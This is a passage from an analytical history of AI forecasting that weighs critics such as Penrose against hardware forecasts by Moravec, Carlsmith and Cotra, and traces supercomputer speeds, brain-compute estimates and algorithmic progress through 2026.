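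Readers may have bought the book for its physics. The publisher's selection of praise includes the Sunday Times's description of it as perhaps "the most engaging and creative tour of modern physics" ever written. The MIT computer scientist Doyle, in the commentary *Roger Penrose's The Emperor's New Mind* (1990), also found it worth reading "for the survey of physics alone". In The New York Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith predicted that most readers would learn a lot about quantum dynamics or black holes without seeing what these had to do with brains. The sales are therefore poor evidence that the public accepted Penrose's conclusion.

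AI researchers disagreed with Penrose. Minsky told Time that he was "just plain wrong", and the psychologist David Rumelhart, who had helped to develop back-propagation, said that Penrose defined intelligence too narrowly by making it depend on consciousness. McCarthy (1989) complained in a review for the American Mathematical Society that Penrose's book ignored forty years of AI research.

Maynard Smith was more sympathetic. He suspected that the brain is partly an analogue computer, meaning that it solves some problems by using physical models of them. To find the distance between two towns, a digital computer would apply Pythagoras's theorem to their map coordinates, but a person could lay matches end to end between them on the map. The brain contains several map-like copies of the image on the retina. In owls, a map of where sounds come from lies over a map of what the eyes see. Maynard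 Smith thought this arrangement would be hard to explain if the brain never used the maps as maps. If he was right, a digital computer might still get the same answers, but the number of events in the brain would be a poor guide to how many operations the computer needed. He found little support for Penrose's suggestion that the brain is a quantum computer.

Penrose also reviewed the leading hardware forecast, Moravec's *Mind Children*, in The New York Review of Books of 1 February 1990. According to Penrose, Moravec thought human-level robots would need computers a thousand times as powerful as the best then available, and a million times as powerful as those in robotics laboratories, and expected such robots in forty years. Penrose thought this might not be "absurdly unreasonable" for someone who believed that thinking is only computation, but he warned that too little was known about most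 parts of the brain to extrapolate from the retina to the whole brain. He still held that no increase in speed would let computers understand anything.

Penrose also objected to calling a computer "equivalent" to an animal. Moravec had compared the robots of the 1980s to spiders. Penrose argued that a spider's nervous system only has to keep the spider alive and help it reproduce, whereas a general-purpose computer that could do the same could also do an enormous number of other things, so it would have to be far superior to the spider. This is a fair criticism of the word, but it does not affect Moravec's estimate much, because he wanted to know how powerful a computer must be to do an animal's job, whatever else it could do.

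In his review, Penrose complained that Moravec never mentioned that anyone disputed his assumptions. He pointed out that if Searle, one of the critics, was right, computers might well overtake people within forty years and run the world without being conscious. He did not cite weak computers as a reason for doubt.

The press also covered the enthusiasts. *Book Reviews of Mind Children*, a list on Moravec's university website, includes reviews in The Washington Post, The New York Times and The New Yorker, all from the three months around the end of 1988. The New Yorker review, *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), ran five pages. Moravec later reviewed *Shadows of the Mind* in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995).

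Most of this publicity came before Vinge spoke in March 1993. It helps explain why he thought the critics had good press, but it cannot confirm a forecast about later years.

### The collapse of expert systems

Newspaper readers of the 1980s also had a more practical reason to doubt AI. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists to a narrow task. One such program, R1, selected the components for each customer's order at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

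In a history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) concluded that this boom was mostly about selling expert systems, not about human-level AI. A 1982 article in Fortune opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of "genuine intelligence", but most of it was about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. A 1984 article in the magazine reported that Minsky and Schank thought the new products largely used twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. Both men thought that important advances would have to wait for better programming. If they were right, faster hardware had produced a commercial boom without bringing human-level AI noticeably closer.

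At a 1984 panel discussion, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that expectations were too high and that the field should discipline itself and educate the public to avoid an "AI winter". Three years later the market collapsed for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. Ordinary workstations had become fast enough to do the same work for less. In 1988 the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American military programme, cancelled new spending on AI, according to *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point in about 1999, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, an article in Communications of the ACM.

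The companies that stopped buying could explain their disappointment without a theory of consciousness. Lisp machines failed partly because other computers had improved so quickly, so slow computers alone don't explain it either.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

The best measurement of press coverage comes from Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected every article The New York Times published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million, and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

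Fast and Horvitz paid three online workers to rate each paragraph on five-point scales for how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. The workers also marked which hopes and fears from a list the paragraph expressed. Fast and Horvitz discarded paragraphs with an average relevance of three or less. They grouped the rest by article and year, and counted an article as optimistic if its average rating was above three and pessimistic if it was below. The workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was related to AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

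Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as expressing a particular hope or fear if at least one of three workers marked it that way. They chose this rule after checking the paragraphs marked as expressing fear of military AI. When one vote was enough, 81% of the marked paragraphs did express that fear. Requiring two votes removed all the mistakes but also lost 41% of the genuine cases. Fast and Horvitz accepted the mistakes because many of the hopes and fears were rare. Fear of losing control of AI, for example, appeared only 231 times in thirty years.

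| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all articles that discuss AI | Fell after 1987, lowest in 1995, rose steeply from late 2009 |
| Optimistic compared with pessimistic articles | About two to three times as many over the whole period |
| Complaints that AI was progressing too slowly | Highest in 1988, lower since, with a recent rise |
| Fear of losing control of AI | More than three times as common, as a share of AI articles, as in the 1980s |
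| Hope that AI would improve work | Less common than in the past |
| Fear that AI would harm work | Sharp rise in recent years |

Fast and Horvitz also tracked hopes that a singularity would benefit humanity and fears that it would harm or replace people. They plotted both but did not discuss either trend, and warned that some of their data were sparse, so their study is little help in judging how interest in the singularity changed. They found that the link between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s, when Vinge was presenting his forecast. This suggests many readers of the time encountered intelligent machines mainly as fiction, though an article can mention science fiction and still take the subject seriously.

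The ratio of two or three optimistic articles to every pessimistic one does not refute Vinge, because the ratings do not measure belief in machine sapience. A cheerful article about a search engine counts as optimistic even if its writer thinks no machine will ever understand a word, while one about killer robots counts as pessimistic even though its writer assumes the robots will work. There was no category for the claim that machines cannot think, so articles about Searle or Penrose could have been put in almost any category. Fast and Horvitz illustrated fears about AI's ethics with a 2015 article whose writer doubts that machines will ever have morality.

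Complaints about slow progress are the category closest to ordinary scepticism. They peaked in 1988, a year before Penrose's book and eight years after Searle's paper, while companies were losing money on AI. One article that year described an industry in "retrenchment" because it had failed to deliver machines that could recognise objects or reason like people. Some later articles in this category discussed old complaints rather than new failures, so even this measure exaggerates how sceptical people were at the time.

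The most useful result for testing Vinge's forecast is probably that The New York Times published less about AI in 1995, two years after he made it, than at any other time in the study. Critics may have received more favorable coverage than enthusiasts, but neither side could have received much in the Times.

A newspaper's articles are also only indirect evidence of what its readers expect. To check one trend, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to find fears of losing control in posts on Reddit, a discussion website, from 2010 to 2015. These fears rose in much the same way as in the newspaper. But Reddit did not exist until 2005, so this check could not cover the 1980s or 1990s. The opinion polls they cited were from 2015 and 2016, and nobody had repeated them over time. Like the newspaper articles, they showed more optimism than pessimism, along with growing fear about jobs and human survival.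 Finding out whether people in 1990 expected thinking machines would require polls from that time.

### What experts expected

For experts, there was at least an early survey. In 1972 Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser reports the answers, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

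| Expected wait | Share of respondents | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992–2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

Michie's respondents gave these answers before Lighthill published his report, eight years before Searle's Chinese room and seventeen years before Penrose's book. Those three works therefore cannot explain why many experts expected a long wait. Some may have read Dreyfus, who had published his first attack on AI in 1965. The survey apparently did not ask how confident people were, so its results would not distinguish a respondent who was almost sure of 2030 from one who was guessing.

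Muehlhauser knew of no other survey of this kind until 2005. For the years between, he relied on histories of AI and individual forecasts. He found that the most extravagant predictions came between 1956 and 1973, though people often exaggerate them. I. J. Good, for example, guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to 1994, give or take ten years.

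After about 1973, few experts discussed the possibility that human-level AI might arrive within a few decades. McCarthy said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that this would take between five and 500 years. The wide range fits his belief that nobody could predict when the necessary ideas would come.

Muehlhauser thought that experts had become cautious partly because their early predictions had failed. He was impressed by Dreyfus's 1965 report, which he considered largely correct about the AI of its time. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) also thought Dreyfus had been right about a good deal. But Muehlhauser found that AI researchers hardly responded to the report and often misrepresented it when they did. The record gives more support to the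 simpler explanation that researchers learned from programs that did not work, though they could have learned from Dreyfus without admitting it.

Some experts had never been optimistic. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that simulated nerve networks had at most a few thousand cells, compared with his estimate of ten billion in the brain. He added that even with ten billion components, nobody would know how to connect them. Shannon noted the hardware gap more than a decade before Moravec's essay, but he did not think closing it would be enough.

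Most experts avoided giving dates for human-level AI. One collection of predictions included only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz. All three were based on estimates of when computers would match the brain's power, and Waltz gave a date only for the hardware. The collection is incomplete, since Moravec alone published at least three different dates in those years.

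In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala studied a larger set of 95 predictions. They found that experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, and that experts contradicted one another considerably. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in how Armstrong and Sotala built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. AI Impacts pointed out that their public data did not identify who was an expert.

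Without this result, the study provides no evidence either way on whether experts predict better than other people. The finding that experts disagree widely does not depend on that comparison.

Published predictions are also an unrepresentative sample of expert opinion. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of them into groups, including five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. (That leaves 19 others, although Muehlhauser gives 29, which would make the total 75.) People who think human-level AI is very far off have less reason to publish a date for it. In Michie's survey, where everyone had to answer, the largest group expected to wait more than fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala's collection appears to count that whole survey as a single prediction. The published dates therefore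 make experts seem more optimistic than they were.

None of these sources can show why expectations were low. Searle's and Penrose's arguments could have persuaded people, but so could the failure of expert systems. Many people may also never have thought about the question, or have known intelligent machines only from films. Separating these causes would require asking people what they expected and why, or comparing readers' expectations before and after they met the critics' arguments. Complaints about slow progress peaked soon after the market collapsed, and AI coverage kept falling for years after Penrose's success. This timing is only a hint that failed products mattered more than philosophy, because newspapers could have lost interest in AI for many other reasons.

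### Bill Joy and the end of Moore's law

Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, who had helped design three families of microprocessors, was unusual in explaining his own change of mind. In the autumn of 1998 he was in a hotel bar with Searle when Kurzweil joined them and argued that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired, Joy (2000) recalled that he had always regarded sentient robots as science fiction, and was taken aback to hear someone he respected describe them as a near-term possibility.

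Searle's argument evidently did not reassure Joy for long, but until 1999 his expectations about hardware did. He thought Moore's law might continue only until about 2010, when chips would reach physical limits, and he saw no guarantee that another technology would be ready to replace them. Then he learned of rapid progress in molecular electronics, which uses single atoms and molecules in place of ordinary transistors. He now expected computers to keep improving at the same rate for another thirty years. By 2030, he wrote, they would probably be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough "to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec".

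The difference between the two beliefs is enormous. If computers double in speed every 18 months, ten years makes them about 100 times as fast, and thirty years makes them about a million times as fast. A personal computer of 2000 ran at roughly 1,000 MIPS, so Moravec's figures for the brain give:

Improvement until 2010: 1,000 MIPS × 100 = 100,000 MIPS, or a thousandth of a brain

Improvement until 2030: 1,000 MIPS × 1,000,000 = 1 billion MIPS, or ten brains

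An ordinary computer would never have come close to Moravec's estimate on the first assumption, but would pass it in the mid-2020s on the second. A supercomputer could have matched the brain even on the first assumption, so Joy's old belief should have reassured him only about cheap machines. But those were the machines he worried about, because he feared technologies that individuals or small groups could misuse without large facilities or rare materials.

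Joy wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, because the software and hardware were so fragile and so clearly unable to think. The prospect of human-level computing power within about thirty years made him wonder whether he was building the tools for a technology that might replace the human species. This is direct evidence that doubts about hardware kept at least one well-informed person from taking human-level AI seriously. But it is only one person's recollection, and the news about molecular electronics also alarmed him because it made him take the dangers of nanotechnology more seriously.

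Joy also moved quickly from computing power to intelligence, writing that advances in computing power seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. He gave no separate estimate for the software. The Register (2000) reported his optimism about Moore's law, but noted that some people had focused instead on his quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Joy had found the passage in Kurzweil's book and was troubled to see some merit in it. Readers who learned of the essay through such coverage may have heard more about Kaczynski than about Joy's forecast for computing power.

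### Software as the remaining obstacle

Joy had spent his career struggling to write reliable software, and concluded that a future full of intelligent machines would probably turn out worse than its supporters imagined. Jaron Lanier drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same experience. He argued in "One Half a Manifesto" (2000) that software does not improve as hardware does. Programs often become larger and slower as computers get faster, and use up whatever power the new machines provide. A small error can also stop a large program from working at all. Lanier therefore saw no reason to expect exponential growth in hardware to produce machines that could take over from people.

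Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related objection in "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011). They granted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that running existing software faster would not be enough. Someone would have to write much more capable software, which they thought required a scientific understanding of how human thought works. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow that work, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more complicated their theories become. Progress in understanding the brain would therefore not speed up as computers had under Moore's law. They thought a singularity was unlikely by 2045, Kurzweil's date, but did not claim it was impossible.

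Kurzweil replied in "Don't Underestimate the Singularity" (2011) that software had improved enormously. His main example was a standard planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about one minute in 2003:

1,000 (faster processors) × 43,000 (better methods) = 43 million times as fast

For this problem, better software contributed 43 times as much as better hardware. That refutes the general claim that software does not improve, but it is weak evidence about human-level AI. Researchers could measure each improvement because they knew exactly what a correct solution to the planning problem was and had a method for finding one, whereas nobody had a similar definition of common sense. Lanier was also writing mainly about large, complicated systems, which can remain unreliable even while particular calculations become much faster.

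Kurzweil's second reply addressed the brain's complexity. He estimated that the human genome, once compressed, contains about 50 million bytes of information, about half of which concerns the brain. He argued that a design that fits into 25 million bytes could not be hopelessly complicated, and that much of the brain's apparent complexity must come from repeated patterns and from learning.

Kurzweil's estimate that the brain's starting instructions fit in 25 million bytes is a reasonable answer to the claim that scientists will keep discovering new special cases forever. But the length of a design does not show how hard it is to find. There are 2^200,000,000 possible sequences of that length, far too many to search by trial and error. The genome also works only inside a living cell, which supplies machinery that the estimate leaves out. The estimate limits how long the starting instructions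 can be, but it doesn't show when anyone will understand them.

Allen and Greaves's argument had a different weakness, because it assumed that people must understand human thought before they can build software that matches it. Waltz had argued in 1988 that such a system would be too large to write by hand and would have to learn for itself. If a machine could learn enough from examples, its designers might not need a theory of the mind, and the complexity brake would slow neuroscience but not necessarily AI.

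## 2008–2026: Computers reach the estimated power of a brain

When Allen, Greaves and Kurzweil argued about software in 2011, the fastest supercomputers had already passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's power. Supercomputers passed the higher estimates of the 1980s and 1990s over the next eleven years. Cheap computers took longer to reach the brain's estimated power, and the date they did so depends on what counts as an operation.

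### When supercomputers passed each estimate

TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, has appeared twice a year since 1993. It ranks them by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. A CM-5, built by Thinking Machines, topped the first list at 59.7 billion FLOP/s.

| Speed passed (FLOP/s) | Computer | Date | Matching estimate of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
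| 10¹² | ASCI Red | June 1997 | Moravec in the 1970s, as he later recalled it |
| 10¹³ | Earth Simulator | June 2002 | Moravec, 1988 |
| 10¹⁴ | BlueGene/L | June 2005 | Moravec, 1998; Bostrom's lower figure |
| 10¹⁵ | Roadrunner | June 2008 | Carlsmith, 2020 |
| 10¹⁶ | K computer | Late 2011 | Merkle's synapse count, 1989 |
| 10¹⁷ | Summit | June 2018 | Bostrom's higher figure |
| 10¹⁸ | Frontier | June 2022 | Schwartz, 1988 |

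If the largest gap suggested at the 1992 workshop is right, computers have still not matched the brain's power. That gap implies 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain, about 45 times the speed of the current record holder, LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen. LineShine entered the TOP500 list in June 2026 at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and kept first place in November (TOP500, 2026).

The record's doubling time T was about 13 months from 1993 to 2008, shorter than most forecasters had assumed. From 2008 to 2026 it was about 20 months.

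The November 2026 Top500 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and the same top ten as in June. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to the companies that run AI data centres, which are buying up the best chips and much of the memory. According to the research group Epoch AI, the two largest AI sites together have the power of 2.1 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. One H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so the two sites have a combined theoretical maximum of about 2 × 10²¹.

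This reverses the situation Moravec complained about, when AI researchers were limited to 1 MIPS. AI companies now own computers that are far faster than any on the list at the arithmetic these companies use.

### Why the units matter

Part of that difference comes from the precision of the arithmetic. A chip can do more operations per second when each number takes up fewer bits, and the rounding errors usually do little harm to neural networks. According to TOP500's June 2026 announcement, El Capitan, the American runner-up, reached 1.809 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 16.7 × 10¹⁸ on a test that allows lower precision. On another test, which requires fetching scattered data as many scientific programs do, LineShine reached only 2.2 × 10¹⁶, a hundredth of its official speed.

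The date when home computers passed 10¹⁴ operations a second depends on whether the operations are counted in 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, released in 2017 at $700, did about 1.1 × 10¹³ operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic. The RTX 2080 Ti of 2018, at $1,200, just passed 10¹⁴ in 16-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, cards at roughly this price did not pass 10¹⁴ until 2025, when the RTX 5090 came out at $2,000. A complete computer with any of these cards costs a few thousand dollars at most.

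| Arithmetic on an RTX 5090 | Maximum operations per second | Brains, by Moravec's 1998 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1/60 |
| 32-bit | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 34 |

Even the most generous of these figures falls short of 10¹⁶.

A 64-bit standard is probably too strict. Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse can have about 26 distinguishable strengths, or fewer than five bits. But Moravec counted instructions in ordinary vision programs, and nobody has worked out how many 4-bit operations would replace one such instruction. The 32-bit date is a reasonable compromise, though it could be off by several years either way.

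### Carlsmith's four methods

The dates also depend on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's study for Open Philanthropy is still the most thorough. He consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarises four methods.

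He gave most weight to what he called the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of modelling the signals between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thought a typical neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second. That gives:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second

He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each event, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. His separate estimate for the computation that determines whether each neuron fires falls in the same range. He guessed that learning would also fit within it, but called this one of his largest uncertainties.

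The firing rate explains much of the disagreement with earlier authors. Bostrom assumed 100 signals per second at each synapse. With Carlsmith's rate, Bostrom's formula gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ instead of 10¹⁷.

The functional method, which Moravec used, takes the computation a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith pointed out that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. For instance, it can anticipate motion and signal when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, and scaling that up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gave this estimate little weight because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

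He also tried the visual cortex. An image-recognition network that classifies ten pictures a second uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, this job takes up 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and doing it as well as a person would take 100 times as much computation:

10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

He described the last two assumptions as "very made-up", and the result deserves no more confidence than they do.

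The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If imitating the brain takes at most one FLOP for each bit it erases, a computer needs no more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to do it. Carlsmith found this assumption plausible but not proven, since a brain might in principle compute while erasing very few bits.

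The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information around. One version suggests that a brain is no more powerful than a single V100, an AI chip that could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000 in 2020. Another, from AI Impacts, gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warned that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample and may have favored low figures. But supercomputers passed through his central range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s between 2002 and 2018, so hardware would already have matched the brain even if his estimate were too low by a fairly large factor.

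### Estimates since 2020

Carlsmith does not appear to have revised his figure, and later authors still build on it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses his 10¹⁵ FLOP per second unchanged. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that brains are very efficient. Its estimate is 10²⁴ FLOP per year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ per second, with an uncertainty of a factor of 100 in each direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ as a convention and states that the question has "no canonical answer".

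A much higher estimate comes from *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025):

86 billion neurons × 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP × 1,000 to 2,000 firings per second = 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

This formula assumes that every neuron fires as fast as it physically can, at least a thousand times Carlsmith's rate. Brain tissue could do this for an instant, but a brain does not do it while thinking. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same formula gives less than 10¹⁵.

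### A simulation with as many neurons as a brain

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used most of LineShine, a record-holding supercomputer, to simulate a network the size of the brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They based the large-scale wiring on magnetic resonance images, which show bundles of fibres but not individual connections.

The program sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, little more than 1% of the computer's official speed. This shows how little of a supercomputer's arithmetic such a program can use, but it isn't another estimate of what the brain needs, because the rate depends on how fast simulated time passes. Simulated neurons send each other huge numbers of small messages, 357 bytes on average, while the links between processors work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Storing the synapses was so demanding that Feng and colleagues had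 the program regenerate many of them as needed, as Izhikevich had done years before.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory and the links between processors now limit simulations of brains the size of a mammal's more than raw speed does. They considered the lack of data a more fundamental problem. Researchers have several complete wiring diagrams of the fruit fly's brain, and models of the worm *C. elegans* now reproduce some behaviours, but nobody has recorded every spike in any animal's whole brain.

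The LineShine simulation has roughly as many parts as a brain, but its builders did not know how a real brain connects them or how strong each connection is. Nobody claims that the simulation thinks. As Waltz expected in 1988, computers became powerful enough to copy a brain before researchers knew enough about the brain to copy it.

### Running a model and training it

Machine learning offers a way around that ignorance, since training finds the connection strengths. It also changes how much computing a project needs. A trained language model can be surprisingly cheap to run. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers and uses each of them in about two operations for every fragment of a word it produces:

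2 × 175 billion × 10 fragments per second = 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s

That is below Carlsmith's central range, though GPT-3 was well short of human level. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have taken a V100 about a century at full speed.

Training can also take far more experience than a person gets. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played 4.9 million games of Go against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

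### Cotra's forecast

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, drafted a report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, that estimates when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI. The term means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because it is defined by its effects, transformative AI is not quite the same as human-level AI.

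Cotra started from Carlsmith's figure and assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much computing to run, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. She then used several comparisons with biology to estimate the training. The lowest takes the computing a brain does between birth and adulthood, which is about a billion seconds:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The highest estimate, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, is based on the computing done by the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors. The estimates in between use the size of the human genome, or the amount of data that neural networks of a given size seem to need. She gave most weight to the neural-network estimates, and only 5% to the single-lifetime estimate and 10% to the evolution estimate.

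To turn these totals into dates, she assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better methods would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest projects would keep growing. Her median date was about 2050.

Cotra's comparisons differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, far more than Bostrom's two estimates of the brain did. That is 56 doublings, which would take 140 years at her rate of price decline alone. Her date therefore depends heavily on how she weights the comparisons, which is a matter of judgement.

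GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was a partial test of whether one human lifetime's worth of brain computation is enough to train a human-level AI. *GATE* cites an estimate that its training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten lifetimes of brain activity by Carlsmith's figure. GPT-4 still could not do most of the work an educated adult can, so one lifetime's worth was evidently not enough with the methods of 2023. Cotra had expected this, since machines learn less from each example than people do.

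### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the use of biological figures to predict when human-level AI would arrive in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He pointed out that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive once computers could draw 20 watts. Evolution and engineers solve problems differently, so the amount of a resource one uses does not determine how much the other will need. He thought that the computing required depended on how well people understood intelligence, and that nobody could use a biological figure to predict when they would understand it.

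Yudkowsky also noticed that such forecasts tend to put AI about thirty years ahead, no matter when people make them. In 1988 Moravec forecast it in 32 to 42 years, and Cotra's median forecast was 30 years.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI, answered that the biological comparisons were useful for setting limits rather than for picking a date. If the amount of computing a brain uses to learn, or even the amount evolution used, would be enough, then AI is unlikely to arrive much later than the date when people can afford that much. The example of the 20 watts doesn't undermine this use of the method, because a brain does show that a certain amount of computing is enough for intelligence. But the method gives only a latest plausible date, and only if someone knows how to use the computing. It can't support the claim that AI will not come sooner, which Vinge's version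 of the hardware argument depended on.

Cotra soon revised her forecast. In a 2022 update she moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040, partly because AI had improved faster than she expected and partly because she now thought a less capable system could be transformative. Her estimate of the brain's computing power had not changed, so Yudkowsky could fairly say that her forecast had never depended mainly on it.

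### The falling requirement

Yudkowsky's point about design can be partly measured, because improving methods should reduce the computing needed for a given ability each year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

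Predicting text is a narrow measure, and most tests of broader abilities last only a few years before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho and others dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025. They gave each model a single number for its ability and each test a number for its difficulty. A model's expected score on a test depends on the difference between the two:

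expected score = S(a × (ability − difficulty))

Here S is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If enough models have taken more than one test, the method can put all the models on the same scale, including those that never took the same test. Ho and his co-authors could then compare how much computing was needed to train models from different years to the same ability. The amount fell somewhat faster than earlier studies had found, but the results were broadly in line with them.

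One number for ability hides a great deal, since a model can be brilliant at mathematics and poor at planning. Developers also choose which tests to aim for. But the direction is clear, and it affects the formula for parity. If the requirement B halves every H years while the available power M doubles every T years, the gap closes from both sides:

t = log₂(B/M) ÷ (1/T + 1/H)

If computing power doubles every 18 months (T) and better methods halve the computation required every eight months (H), a millionfold gap closes in about nine years, instead of the 30 it would take with hardware gains alone. Better methods would contribute more than twice as much as better hardware.

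The calculation has a serious limit when applied to human-level AI, because Ho and his colleagues measured how much less compute it takes to repeat something a model has already done. Nobody knows what B was for a task that no machine could do, so it's impossible to say how far it has fallen.

### Hardware, data and methods in deep learning

The success of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is the best available test of the old argument between Moravec and McCarthy. A turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a network later called AlexNet. Its five best guesses left out the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

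AlexNet needed data, algorithms and computing power. It learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, a collection that did not exist before 2009. It used back-propagation, from the 1980s, with a few newer techniques that made deep networks easier to train. It trained for five or six days on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. The training took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken about 15,000 years on one of the 1-MIPS computers that AI researchers used until 1990.

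This is strong evidence for Moravec's main complaint. No researcher in 1976 could have tested AlexNet's method, even with a complete description of it. But AlexNet's two graphics cards did only about 3 × 10¹² operations a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain, and the largest supercomputers had been that fast since 2000. So for the last twelve years of the wait, fast enough computers existed, but researchers lacked the photographs, the techniques and the willingness to try.

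Hinton, who had helped to develop back-propagation, later gave four reasons why it had disappointed people in the 1980s. He said that the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small and the computers millions of times too slow, but that researchers had also chosen poor starting values for the connections and the wrong kind of artificial neuron.

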